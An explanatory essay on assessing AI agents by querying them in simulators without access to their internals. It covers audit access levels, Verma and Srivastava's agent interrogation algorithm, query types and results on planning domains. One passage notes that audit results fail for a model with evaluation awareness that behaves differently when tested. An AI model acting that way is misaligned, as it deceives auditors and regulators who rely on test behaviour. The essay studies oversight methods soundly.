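# Assessing AI agents from their behaviour in simulators, without access to their internals

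## Testing an AI system without opening it

An outsider can learn a good deal about an AI system by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Software engineers call this black-box testing because the tester uses only the system's inputs and outputs. The method matters for AI oversight because many companies keep their systems' code and training methods private. At Arizona State University, Siddharth Srivastava, Pulkit Verma and colleagues have developed a version for robots and other systems that carry out tasks. Their software puts questions to the system in a simulated world and uses the answers to write a description of what the system can do.

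In November 2026, Miami-Dade County in Florida was considering rules for sidewalk delivery robots, including speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where they may operate, as Cabrera (2026) reported in *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*. An inspector can check a robot's speed with a stopwatch. But if the county also wanted to know whether a robot would wait at the kerb when an ambulance approached, and the maker refused to hand over the control software, the county could either take the maker's word for it or look for evidence elsewhere.

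The robot is an *agent*, an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions in an environment, in this case a pavement with people, kerbs and traffic. The county, or a laboratory working for it, would be a *third-party assessor*, a person or body independent of the developer that tests the system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "third-party" more narrowly, for auditors the audited company did not hire, such as regulators or journalists, and call those it did hire "external". The definition used here covers both.

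The assessor cannot stage an approaching ambulance a thousand times on a public street, so they would use a *simulator*, software that replaces the agent's environment and computes the result of each action. Each test is a *query*, which consists of a starting situation and a task or instruction sequence given to the agent. For example, the robot stands at the corner with a parcel on board, the ambulance is twenty metres away, and the instruction is to deliver to the house opposite. The answer to the query is the robot's subsequent behaviour in the simulator.

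The maker would probably object that its code is a *trade secret*, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned that giving outsiders access can jeopardize developers' trade secrets. It added that a programming interface, which lets outsiders send requests without handling the system itself, reduces the risk.

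### Kinds of access

With *black-box access*, an assessor can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs or actions. With *white-box access*, the assessor can also examine internals such as the code, the weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations (the values a neural network computes on the way to an output). Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car and white-box access to taking the car apart. Some arrangements fall in between, for instance when a developer also discloses the probabilities a model assigned to its possible outputs.

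*Outside-the-box access* covers information about how a system was built and used, such as training methods, data and internal test results. The term comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which also counts source code as outside-the-box. A delivery robot's control program fits better with the internals, because it is part of the machine under test. A maker can give outside-the-box access without giving white-box access. For example, it could show the county every report from its own test track and still refuse to let anyone else instruct the robot.

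Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Like Casper and colleagues, they want auditors to have much deeper access.

### Why testers look at behaviour

Reading a program is sometimes better than testing it. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the example of noughts and crosses, where an analyst can establish from the algorithm alone whether a program plays perfectly. Such analysis becomes difficult or impossible once a system combines many techniques and acts partly at random, so evaluators then have to measure its performance from its behaviour.

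*Safety Beyond Verification* (Srivastava and Fainekos, 2024) describes a further difficulty with agents that take on tasks from their users. Such a robot leaves the factory with code that governs how it computes a plan, but it computes the plan only when a user gives it a task in a particular place. An engineer could therefore read all the code without seeing the plan that will move the robot's wheels.

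Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access to the trained model. This is the weakest form of access to it and lets auditors observe its behaviour but not its internals. They compare what an auditor could conclude from the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the trained weights) and the trained model. The first three are each compatible with many finished models that may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, so only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people will encounter.

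They think the other material can still be useful. They give the example of Facebook, whose ranking of posts around 2017 gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting.

Assessors can also reuse black-box tests on different designs. They can run the same simulated crossings on robots from rival makers, or on the same robot after its maker has replaced the neural network, provided the input and output formats stay the same.

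The assessor's freedom to choose the situations may matter more still. Hernández-Orallo writes a system's average performance as

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where μ is one problem, R(π, μ) is the score of system π on that problem, E takes the expected value over chance variation, and p(μ) is the problem's weight in the total. Whoever picks the problems sets p. Researchers who pick them for their own system, he notes, may end up with what is really a best-case figure. A safety regulator will often care about the worst case, the minimum over all μ, and has to be free to go looking for it.

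New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, gives auditors less freedom. Cen and Alur say the city's rules require auditors to use historical data, and allow test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. Under a comparable rule for delivery robots, auditors could not test how a robot responds to an ambulance until a robot had encountered one in use.

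To decide how much evidence is enough, Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis acts as a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The choice of presumption has large practical effects, as an invented example shows. Suppose the county presumes that a robot fails to yield in at least one of every 1,000 crossings on average, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly clearing a robot that bad. If the crossings are independent, the robot must complete 2,995 in a row without a failure, because 0.999 to the power 2,995 is just under 0.05. If the county instead presumes that the robot's average failure rate is no more than one in 1,000, two failures in 100 crossings are enough to overturn the presumption at the same 5 per cent level, but one is not. The need for thousands of trials is a strong practical reason to use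 a simulator, but the arithmetic holds for the real street only if the simulated crossings resemble the real ones.

Cen and Alur claim too much, at least for agents, when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences during an audit. The guarantee is plausible for a hiring tool that gives an application the same score in an audit as in real use. It fails for a robot tested in a simulator, because the robot's behaviour there depends partly on the simulator. It also fails for a model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use, if the model acts on the difference.

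### Where the proposal for agents came from

Srivastava set out the idea in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (2021), a short "Blue Sky Ideas" paper for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He wanted a way to compare AI systems with very different designs by how well they suit their operators. He began with the common-sense principle that an AI system must make it easy for its operators to use it safely. But the maker of an unsafe system can always reply that the operator lacked training, so he proposed a stricter principle, that *learning* to operate the system safely must itself be easy. Under this principle, the system must train its operators, and someone has to measure how well each system does this, whatever its internal design.

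In a few lines on the last page, he suggested doing the measuring by connecting the system to a simulator, giving it high-level instructions and observing its responses. He considered this "minimal query-response interface" a natural requirement, since developers already test their systems with simulators and the systems have to take instructions from users anyway. He still expected more transparent systems to be easier to evaluate.

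*Asking the Right Questions* (2021), by Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, describes a customer who wants a robot to fetch groceries but is unsure whether it can. The customer could ask a human courier whether it would be all right to bring refrigerated items in a regular bag, and a "yes" in summer would be a bad sign. An "agent-assessment module" questions the robot by having it execute a sequence of instructions in a simulator and treating the outcome as the answer. The module uses these answers to build a model of the robot in terms that the customer has chosen.

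Further papers extended the method to agents that change after deployment and to actions with uncertain outcomes. Verma and Srivastava (2024) summarise this work in *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems*. Verma brought the work together as "third-party autonomous assessment" in his doctoral dissertation, *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2024). He wanted the method to work for different types of AI system and to produce an accurate description that its user could understand. He also wanted it to demand little of the developer, because manufacturers might otherwise not support the assessment.

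### The argument in steps

Put in general form, the case for assessing agents this way runs as follows.

1. Developers already test their agents in simulators.
2. An agent must accept instructions to be usable.
3. Observed behaviour can reveal what the agent can do, and under which conditions.
4. Therefore an assessor who can instruct the agent in a simulator needs no access to its internals.

Premise 1 is a claim about industry practice, and Srivastava gave no figures for it. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) calls the availability of agents with simulators "a common assumption". Even if the premise is true, a simulator kept at the developer's site does not necessarily help an outsider. Useful evidence would show who controls the simulator and its *fidelity*, or how closely its results match what happens in the real environment.

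Premise 2 is almost true by definition for a system that carries out tasks for its users, but the form of the instructions varies. A robot may accept a fixed list of commands, while an agent built on a language model takes free text, and a method that works for one may not work for the other.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Experiments in which an algorithm tries to reconstruct a known agent from its answers can support this premise, while research on evaluation awareness and on faults that ordinary tests miss can count against it.

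The conclusion goes further than the premises, which concern what an agent can do. A regulator may need to know other things. Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and intent affects blame in much of US law. Testing without access to internals may also fail to protect the maker's secrets. Someone who collects enough of the system's answers may be able to copy its abilities, which is one form of *model extraction*, so evidence on how much the answers reveal matters too.

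### What the authors claim and what others infer

The Arizona State researchers developed their method for users. Srivastava called for "independent evaluation" in his 2021 paper, but he did not mention regulators or intellectual property, or discuss who should supply the simulator. He expected the pressure on developers to come from the market, because the public would more readily adopt products that are easier to assess. Verma and colleagues mentioned external simulators only briefly, noting that an agent with its own reliable simulator may not need one. Srivastava and Fainekos referred once to "regulatory guidelines", as a source of safety considerations alongside the user's own wishes. In their 2025 conference tutorial, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, Srivastava and Verma still asked how a user would know whether it is safe to assign a certain task to an AI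 system.

Verma came closest to the trade-secret argument in AIhub's *Interview with Pulkit Verma* (2024), where he said that manufacturers are "often hesitant to share their internal workings" but did not say why. The argument itself comes from Cen and Alur, who say that an auditor who sees only outputs learns little about the implementation, which can allay companies' fears. Combining their argument with the Arizona State method suggests that a regulator could judge an agent in an independently supplied simulator while the maker keeps its secrets. This inference is reasonable, but it goes beyond what Srivastava proposed in 2021.

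Skysong Innovations' *Independent Audit and Assessment Framework for AI Systems* (2024), an offer to license the technology, contains the most direct link to regulators. The invention, by Srivastava and Verma, consists of a specification of the queries that an AI system must accept and the outputs it must return, and a tool that generates the queries. Skysong Innovations notes that the method requires no access to source code. It lists "regulatory and compliance agencies" among the possible users but reports no trial with any agency.

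## What the developer supplies and what stays hidden

To question an agent with the Arizona State method, an assessor needs a list of the instructions the agent accepts and a simulator in which the agent can carry them out. The assessor also needs a *vocabulary* of true-or-false statements (predicates) that describe situations, such as "the package is in the truck". The developer has to supply the list, and the assessor or the user the assessor works for supplies the vocabulary. Either side can provide the simulator, but the developer has to make sure the agent runs in it.

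### The list of instructions

Each entry on the list gives an instruction's name and the objects it applies to, for example `load_truck(package, truck, location)`, but not when the instruction will work or what it will change. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a café robot with an instruction called `pick-item`. A user could tell the robot to pick up a can from any table, but could not know from the name that the robot needs an empty arm and a charged battery.

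The assessor fills in what the list leaves out, producing a *capability model*, a readable description of the conditions under which each capability works and its possible outcomes. A *capability* is something the agent can bring about when asked, such as delivering a package, and it may take many smaller actions.

The list usually gives away little, because customers need most of it anyway. The greater risk for a regulator is an incomplete list. If the maker of a delivery robot leaves out an override mode that only its staff use, the assessor will not test that mode.

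### A compatible simulator

A simulator is compatible with an agent if it presents each situation in the input format the agent's software uses and turns the agent's commands into changes in the simulated world. For a pavement robot, this could mean generating camera images and computing how the wheels respond on a wet kerb.

The assessor must also be able to start the agent from a chosen situation. In their 2021 experiments, Verma and colleagues collected starting states by having the agent move at random through the simulated environment, and used at most 60 of them in each test domain. Random movement may never produce a state in which an ambulance is twenty metres away while the robot is carrying a parcel, so a safety assessor would want to set up such states directly.

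### The vocabulary and its rules

Every statement in the vocabulary needs a rule for working out, from the state of the simulator, whether the statement is true. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, illustrate this with a simulator of toy blocks that records each block's position as coordinates x, y and z, where z is the height. Their rule for "a is on b" is

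on(a, b) is true when z(a) > z(b), x(a) = x(b) and y(a) = y(b).

The example shows that such vocabularies can be inaccurate. In a tower of three blocks, the rule counts the top block as being on the bottom one, because it checks only that one block is higher than the other and in the same column. An assessor who overlooked this would incorrectly describe a robot that was working perfectly.

The agent does not need to know the vocabulary, because the rules apply to the simulator's states. The assessor can therefore describe the same agent differently for different readers. In his interview with AIhub, Verma compared this to explaining an autonomous car to an automobile engineer and to a middle school student.

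The rules need statements to work on, so if the simulator returns only pictures, the assessor has to write classifiers that recognise each statement in an image. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, did this for two simple simulated environments, Sokoban and Doors, and recovered the correct model in both, but writing classifiers for a busy street would be much harder.

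The simulator must also track whatever the statement is about. In Verma and colleagues' example, a customer is worried about refrigerated groceries in a regular bag. An assessor can add "the food is still cold" to the vocabulary only if the simulator models temperature. Otherwise the finished description will omit what the customer asked about.

### A query and its answer

The basic question in the 2021 method is the *plan-outcome query*. The assessor specifies a starting state s and a plan π, a sequence of instructions. The answer is a pair ⟨ℓ, s′⟩, where ℓ is the number of steps the agent completed before it finished or got stuck, and s′ is the state it ended in.

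In an example from Verma and colleagues, truck t1 and package p1 are both at location l1. The plan is to load the package, drive to location l2 and unload. If every step succeeds, the answer is three steps completed, with the truck and package at l2. If the package can be loaded but the truck cannot drive away, the answer is one step completed, with the package in the truck and the truck still at l1.

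A stranger plan can be more informative. Suppose the assessor orders the truck to load the same package twice:

- Start: at(t1, l1), at(p1, l1)
- Plan: load_truck(p1, t1, l1), load_truck(p1, t1, l1)
- Answer: ℓ = 1, with at(t1, l1) and in(p1, t1)

In the agent's true model, which the assessor cannot see, loading requires both the truck and the package to be at the location. Once the package is in the truck, "the package is at l1" becomes false, so the second attempt to load it fails. An assessor who assumed that this statement stayed true after loading would have predicted two completed steps, and learns from the failure that the assumption was wrong.

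The answer doesn't include a reason for the failure. The truck might equally be unable to take any package it already holds. The assessor needs further queries to tell these explanations apart, and an interrogation algorithm selects them.

### The assessment requirement

In their 2024 technical report *Learning Causally Accurate Models for Autonomous Assessment of Deterministic Black-Box Agents*, Verma and Srivastava formally define what an agent must do to be assessed this way. They call this the *assessment requirement* and write it as ρ, a relation between queries and answers. It specifies which answers are acceptable for each query but does not restrict how the agent is designed.

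For a plan-outcome query with starting state s₀ and instructions a₁, …, aₙ, the answer ⟨ℓ, s_ℓ⟩ is acceptable if

a_i(s_{i−1}) = s_i for every i from 1 to ℓ, and either ℓ = n or the agent cannot execute a_{ℓ+1} in s_ℓ.

Here a_i(s_{i−1}) is the state that results when the agent carries out instruction a_i in state s_{i−1}. The agent must complete the first ℓ instructions, these must lead to the state in the answer, and the agent may stop only if it has finished the plan or cannot go on. Verma and Srivastava's printed formula covers only plans that stop early, and its index runs only to ℓ − 1. The version above follows their written definition of the answer, in which ℓ = n for a completed plan.

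In the double-loading example, "one step" satisfies the requirement, but "no steps" does not because the truck can load the package once. The assessor does not know beforehand what the truck can do, however, and so cannot use the requirement to recognise a correct answer. If an agent could load the package but did not, the assessor would record an inability.

It also assumes that each instruction has a single predictable result. In their 2021 analysis, Verma and Srivastava treat a failed instruction as one that leaves the world unchanged. This does not cover a robot that drops and breaks a parcel while trying to load it, which is a failure a regulator would want to know about.

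### Execution and testimony

When an agent is assessed with an external simulator, the assessment software takes the simulated outcome as the agent's answer. The answers are therefore not the agent's own testimony, even though Verma and Srivastava phrase their samples in the first person ("I can execute the plan till step ℓ"). This lets an assessor examine an agent that cannot describe itself. Verma and colleagues also made this point in 2023, writing that the agent need not have access to a model of what its own instructions do, as long as it can act.

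An agent may instead answer from a simulator of its own, such as the look-ahead model that some planning systems use to predict the results of their actions. The assessor is then asking what the agent expects to happen, so the finished model reflects what Verma and colleagues call the agent's "self-assessment". If a truck's look-ahead model wrongly predicts that the truck can carry two packages, the assessor will credit it with a capability it lacks. Verma and colleagues limit this option to agents whose built-in simulators are reliable, but an outsider could hardly establish that without watching the agent act. Putting the same queries to the agent both ways would be useful, since the differences would show where the agent misjudges itself.

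Observed execution is weaker evidence when the developer runs the simulator and passes on only the results, because the assessor is then relying on the developer's testimony.

The assessor would need fewer queries if the agent had to give more information in its answers. Verma and Srivastava (2021) analyse an *action-precondition query*, which the agent must answer by stating the condition that was missing when an instruction failed. Two such queries per instruction would be enough, one in a state where the instruction fails and one where it succeeds. A logistics domain with six instructions would therefore need 12 queries, whereas their algorithm needed 68 plan-outcome queries.

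The saving creates more work for the agent. If it has no explicit model of its own instructions, it has to try the instruction in every possible state to find out which condition was missing, whereas a plan-outcome query never requires more steps than the plan contains. A regulator could also object that the stated reason for a failure is again the agent's testimony, and that the assessor cannot observe that reason in the simulator. Verma and Srivastava do not raise this objection.

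### What later versions require

The original method has the agent execute plans from chosen states and needs only the step count and the final state in return. Later versions relax some of these requirements and add others.

The capability-discovery method of Verma and colleagues does not require a list of capabilities. They tested it on computer games, including one based on *The Legend of Zelda*, where the agent's basic actions are keystrokes and a user would learn almost nothing from a list of them. Their software first gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through. It then picks out changes that the vocabulary can express, such as a monster dying. Finally, it asks yes-or-no questions about whether the agent can get from one given state to another by any means it has. The agent must therefore accept a target state as a task, and the assessor must be able to write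 that state in the agent's format.

The same paper argues that simulator access would let developers keep "proprietary controls on internal software" while supporting calls for assessment and regulation. It gives this as a reason why simulator access is a fair assumption. The paper states the trade-secret argument more directly than Verma did in his remark to AIhub three years later.

In their overview, Verma and Srivastava describe a 2022 version for agents that change after deployment. It starts from an earlier model of the agent and a small set of observations of its behaviour. The assessor does not have to start from scratch, but someone must already have produced the earlier model.

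The 2023 method of Verma and colleagues handles instructions whose results vary. The assessor sends a *policy*, a rule that determines the next instruction from the current state, instead of a fixed plan. For the café robot, the policy might be to pick up an item if the arm is empty, carry it to the dishwasher and put it in. The query also contains a stopping condition, a limit on the number of steps, and the number of attempts. The assessor learns whether the robot met the condition at least once and receives a record of every step of every attempt, which is far more information than a count and a final state. The method can run without a simulator where real-world trials are safe.

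Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, require more of the simulator. It must be able to:

- reset to an initial state
- return to any state it has already been in
- step forward, by computing the result of a given low-level action
- list the possible actions.

The software finds a first set of capabilities by taking a random walk through the simulator, so the developer does not have to list any. It then gives the agent short-term objectives, such as "this location is clean", and records the sequence of states that follows. In the experiments, it ran each query 25 times and had up to two days for most test problems, so a developer would have to provide access for days.

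A real pavement cannot be returned to an earlier state, so this version depends on a simulator more heavily than the 2023 one. Even in a simulator, returning to an earlier state may not be enough, because an agent that remembers its previous attempt could behave differently on the second run. The developer would then also have to provide a way to clear the agent's memory. Bramblett and colleagues define the agent's behaviour as depending only on the state of the environment and the current objective, and they do not list a function for clearing memory.

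### The specification offered for licensing

Skysong Innovations advertises a package in which the *AI Interface Specification* specifies the queries and outputs, and the *AI Assessment Tool* generates the queries. The tool also describes the system's capabilities in logical notation and in natural language, for users and auditors. The specification does not restrict a system's internal design, so an assessor could in principle use one tool on products from many makers.

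The licensing notice does not describe the queries or the outputs, so a developer cannot tell whether the specification requires only a step count and a final state, or complete records of repeated runs. These would reveal quite different amounts of information. The nearest public equivalent is the assessment requirement that the same two inventors published in the same year. Skysong Innovations mentions health care, autonomous driving and financial services as critical uses of AI, but the requirement assumes predictable results and a fully visible environment, which hospitals and roads seldom offer. To make the specification compulsory, a regulator would probably first have to publish it in full and agree terms with the university.

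### What each item gives away

None of the versions requires the developer to hand over source code, weights or training data. Brundage and colleagues list other material an auditor might want, including documentation, logs and "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. The interface doesn't provide any of this, or proof that the agent in the simulator is the one being sold.

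The table sets out what each item discloses taken by itself. A large collection of answers may reveal more than any single one.

| Item | Supplied by | What it discloses | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of instructions | Developer | Names of instructions and the objects they apply to | How the agent carries them out, when they work, and any instruction left off the list |
| Connection to a simulator | Developer, with whoever provides the simulator | The form of the agent's inputs and commands | Control software, weights and planning method |
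| Simulator functions (reset, return, step, list actions) | Whoever provides the simulator | Available low-level actions and their simulated effects | How the agent chooses among those actions |
| Vocabulary and its rules | Assessor or user | Nothing about the agent, though the assessor must be able to read the simulator's states | Anything the vocabulary cannot express or the simulator does not track |
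| Answer to a plan-outcome query | Agent's execution in the simulator | Number of steps completed and the final state | Intermediate states and the reason for any failure |
| Answer to a query about reaching a state | Agent's execution in the simulator | Whether the agent got there | The agent's method of finding a route |
| Records of repeated runs | Agent's execution in the simulator | Every recorded state and how often each outcome occurred | The computation behind each choice |
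| Answer from the agent's built-in simulator | Agent | What the agent predicts it would do | Whether the prediction is correct |

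## How an interrogation algorithm works out what an agent can do

A step count and a final state show how one run went, but a customer or regulator wants to know something more general, such as when a truck can load a package. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which Verma and colleagues published in 2021, works this out by elimination. It builds a description of the agent one detail at a time and, for each detail, looks for a test whose result would depend on which of the remaining possibilities is true.

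### Preconditions and effects

The finished description lists the preconditions and effects of each instruction. A *precondition* is a statement that must be true, or must be false, before the agent can carry out the instruction. An *effect* is a statement that the instruction makes true or false. Planning researchers have used this format since 1971, when Fikes and Nilsson introduced it in a program called STRIPS. In the truck's true model, the entry for loading is:

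- Preconditions: the truck is at the location, and the package is at the location
- Effects: the package is in the truck, and the package is no longer at the location

For each instruction, every statement in the vocabulary can appear in two places, as a precondition and as an effect. As a precondition, it may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter. As an effect, it may become true, become false, or stay as it was. The algorithm has to pick one of the three options for each combination of statement, instruction and place. Verma and colleagues call this combination a "pal tuple", after predicate, action and location, but "item" is simpler.

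The number of possible models grows very quickly with the number of instructions and statements. Each pair of an instruction and a statement has three options in two places, which gives nine combinations. Verma and colleagues exclude two of these, because an instruction that requires a statement to be true cannot also make it true, and the same goes for false. That leaves seven combinations per pair. Two instructions and five statements make ten pairs, so there are 7 to the power 10 possible models, or about 282 million. Checking one per second would take almost nine years. The Logistics domain, which the truck comes from, has six instructions and 18 statements, which allow roughly 10 to the power 91 models.

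Asking the agent about each item directly would not work either, since it may have no model of its own instructions.

### One round of questioning

The algorithm starts with an empty model, in which it has decided nothing. A model with some items still undecided is a *partial model*. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Pick an undecided item, such as whether the truck must be at the location before it can load.
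2. Make three copies of the partial model, one for each option.
3. For each pair of copies, find a *distinguishing query*, meaning a query to which the two candidate models predict different answers.
4. Put the query to the agent in the simulator.
5. Discard any copy whose prediction conflicts with the agent's answer.

The software finds the query using a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of instructions leading from a starting state to a goal. The software merges the two copies into one artificial planning problem, which tracks every statement twice, once as each copy predicts it. An instruction is available if at least one copy allows it. The goal is reached when the two predicted states differ, or when only one copy allows the next instruction. The sequence the planner finds is the query. Verma and colleagues prove that this artificial problem has a solution exactly when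 a distinguishing query exists from the given starting state.

The queries tend to be short. The copies differ in only one item, so the plan always ends with the instruction that item belongs to, and any earlier instructions only set up the right situation. The longest plans in the experiments had three instructions. Verma and colleagues used an existing planner, Fast Downward, and got similar results with another.

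A partial model that is wrong about one item stays wrong however the software fills in the rest, so rejecting it also rejects every more detailed model built from it. One rejection removes three models at the next level of detail, nine at the level after that, and so on. In the example with 282 million models, if a run shows that one precondition cannot be "must be false", the software can eliminate about 81 million models without writing any of them down.

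A partial model can predict the wrong result even when everything in it is correct, because it has gaps. In their 2024 report, Verma and Srivastava illustrate this with a truck that can load and unload. The software has an empty model and is trying to decide whether a package must be in the truck before the agent can unload it. It places the truck and the package together and orders the agent to load and then unload, and the agent completes both steps. The correct copy of the model, in which the package must be in the truck, predicts that unloading will fail, because the software has not yet established that loading puts the package there. The incorrect copy, in which the package must not be in the truck, predicts that both steps will succeed, so a simple comparison with the agent's behaviour would reject the correct copy.

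The software prevents this by adding a temporary "unknown" marker wherever the partial model has a gap about the statement in question. With this marker, loading and then unloading no longer counts as a test that separates the copies, so the planner has to find a better one, such as starting with the package already in the truck and ordering the agent to unload it.

### When the agent cannot carry out the query

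The software cannot reject any copy of the model based on a run that the agent cannot finish. Suppose it has established that the truck must be at the location and is now testing whether loading puts the package in the truck. It has not yet considered where the package has to be, so the planner may propose a run with the truck at l1 and the package somewhere else. One copy predicts that the package will end up in the truck, and another predicts no change. The agent completes no steps because there is no package at l1 to load. The first copy has the effect right, so it would be a mistake to reject it because of a precondition that the software has not yet considered.

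When an instruction fails, the algorithm looks for the condition that was missing. It searches its starting states for one that includes everything that was true when the agent failed, and in which the instruction works. Marpally (2021) explains in *Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation* how the algorithm can then isolate the missing condition. It starts from a state in which every statement is true and removes each statement that the instruction doesn't need. The remaining statements are the instruction's preconditions. A failed query still helps, because it settles items that the algorithm had not yet reached.

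The rule printed in the 2021 paper, and again in the 2024 report, is different and appears to contain a mistake. It adds statements to the state in which the agent failed and records a statement as irrelevant if adding it makes the instruction work. In the truck example, adding "the package is at l1" makes loading work, so the rule would record the package's position as irrelevant even though it was the missing condition. The software recovered the correct models in the experiments, so it probably does not follow the printed rule.

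Removing statements one at a time is also harder in a simulator than in theory. Marpally worked with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes blocks onto goal squares. A Sokoban state without a player makes no sense, so the simulator rejects it and reports zero completed steps, just as it would if the agent had been unable to act. Marpally therefore uses another test for simulators, which treats a statement as a precondition only if the instruction never works without it. Applying this test properly means searching every possible state, which usually takes too much computation, and he warns that the final model may contain spurious preconditions.

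A spurious precondition is dangerous for a regulator because it makes the agent seem less capable than it is. If the pavement robot happened to cross the road only in daylight during its tests, the description could list daylight as a condition for crossing. The county might then conclude that the robot stays off the road at night.

### The truck example worked through

The whole procedure can be shown with the load instruction and three statements: "the truck is at l1", "the package is at l1" and "the package is in the truck". These give six items and 343 possible models. The rules above lead to four runs, each a single order to load.

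| Run | Truck at l1 | Package at l1 | Package in truck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | False | Works. The package is now in the truck and no longer at l1 |
| B | False | True | False | Fails |
| C | True | False | False | Fails |
| D | True | True | True | Works, if the simulator can create this state |

The software first tests whether the truck has to be at l1. Run A succeeds with the truck there, which rules out the copy in which the truck must be elsewhere. Run B fails, and it differs from A only in the truck's position, so the truck's presence at l1 is a precondition.

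The software next works out the effect on "the package is in the truck". The planner generates run C, which fails because the package is not at l1. C differs from A only in the position of the package, so the software records the package's presence at l1 as a second precondition and returns to the effect. It stores the agent's answers and does not repeat queries, so it uses the result of run A. That run ended with the package in the truck, which contradicts both the copy that predicted no change and the copy that predicted "false".

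The final state of run A also shows the two remaining effects. The package is no longer at l1, so loading makes that statement false. The truck has not moved, so loading doesn't change its location. Because one load is enough to show this, the agent doesn't need to be told to load the same package twice, as in the earlier example. The algorithm would also count the double load as a failed query, since the agent stops after the first step.

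The remaining question is whether the package must be outside the truck before loading. Run A rules out the option that it must already be inside. To choose between "must be outside" and "does not matter", the assessor needs run D, in which the package starts both in the truck and at l1. A purely symbolic agent can start from such a state. A realistic simulator would not allow it, which would leave two possible models, but their predictions are the same for every situation that can occur, so the customer loses nothing. Either way, the customer learns from the description that the agent can load the package if the truck and the package are at the same place.

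### What the theorem guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that every model it returns is *functionally equivalent* to the agent's true model, meaning that both give the same answers to the queries. The proof relies on the software discarding a copy only after a completed run contradicts it, when no later detail could make the copy fit that run. The algorithm finishes because every round settles at least one item and the number of items is finite.

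The theorem depends on three assumptions about the agent and its environment:

- The same instruction in the same state always has the same result.
- The assessor can observe the whole state.
- The agent's true model can be written in the given vocabulary, as lists of preconditions and effects.

The third assumption is the most demanding, and it can fail in two ways. First, the vocabulary may lack a statement that matters. If the truck cannot lift packages above 20 kilograms and no statement mentions weight, two situations can have the same description but different results. The software might never discover the conflict, because it reuses the stored answer when a query comes up again. Second, the format may be too simple even if the vocabulary is adequate. A list of conditions that must all hold at once cannot describe a robot that crosses when the light is green *or* the road is empty.

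The proof also assumes that the stock of starting states is varied enough. The planner tries these states one after another. If none leads to a distinguishing query, the algorithm keeps both copies and treats them as equivalent, although a state outside the stock might have told them apart. This could easily happen in a complicated environment if the stock is small and was collected by random movement.

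Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the model is only correct "as per the simulations", so a programming error in the simulator will carry over into the model. An assessor who runs out of time still has a partial model and can see which questions are still open. The number of settled items gives a running estimate of how complete the model is.

### Ten planning domains

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten domains from the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare planning programs on standard problems. They gave an agent the rules of one domain, hid the rules from the algorithm, and counted the queries the algorithm needed to recover them. The table also includes Sokoban and Doors, the two domains where the simulator returned pictures. In the table, a statement counts once for each way of applying it to an instruction's objects, so "the truck is at the location"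 and "the package is at the location" count separately. The number of items is twice the number of statements times the number of instructions.

| Domain | Statements | Instructions | Items to decide | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Miconic | 10 | 4 | 80 | 39 |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 144 | 63 |
| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 170 | 41 |
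| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 308 | 134 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Sokoban (images) | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors (images) | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

The algorithm recovered the correct model every time. In nine of the ten competition domains, it took between 5 and 25 milliseconds per query. Logistics, one of these nine, needed less than two seconds in total. The tenth, the card game Freecell, took more than two seconds per query and about twenty minutes in total.

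Verma and Srivastava conclude that the number of queries grows with the number of items. The trend is clear but loose. For example, Barman has 40 per cent more items than Freecell but needed a third fewer queries.

These results are good evidence that the search is efficient, but weaker evidence that the method would suit a commercial robot, because the setup guaranteed the theorem's most demanding assumption. The hidden rules were already written as preconditions and effects, in the same vocabulary that the algorithm received.

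### Choosing the tests or only watching

Verma and colleagues also compared their algorithm with FAMA, a program that Aineto, Celorrio and Onaindia published in 2019. FAMA doesn't choose the tests but learns from records of behaviour, in this case randomly generated runs of three instructions. It sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more runs, so nobody could have told when to stop. It could not learn the Termes model, which includes conditions that must be false. It generated an incorrect planning problem for Logistics and ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman.

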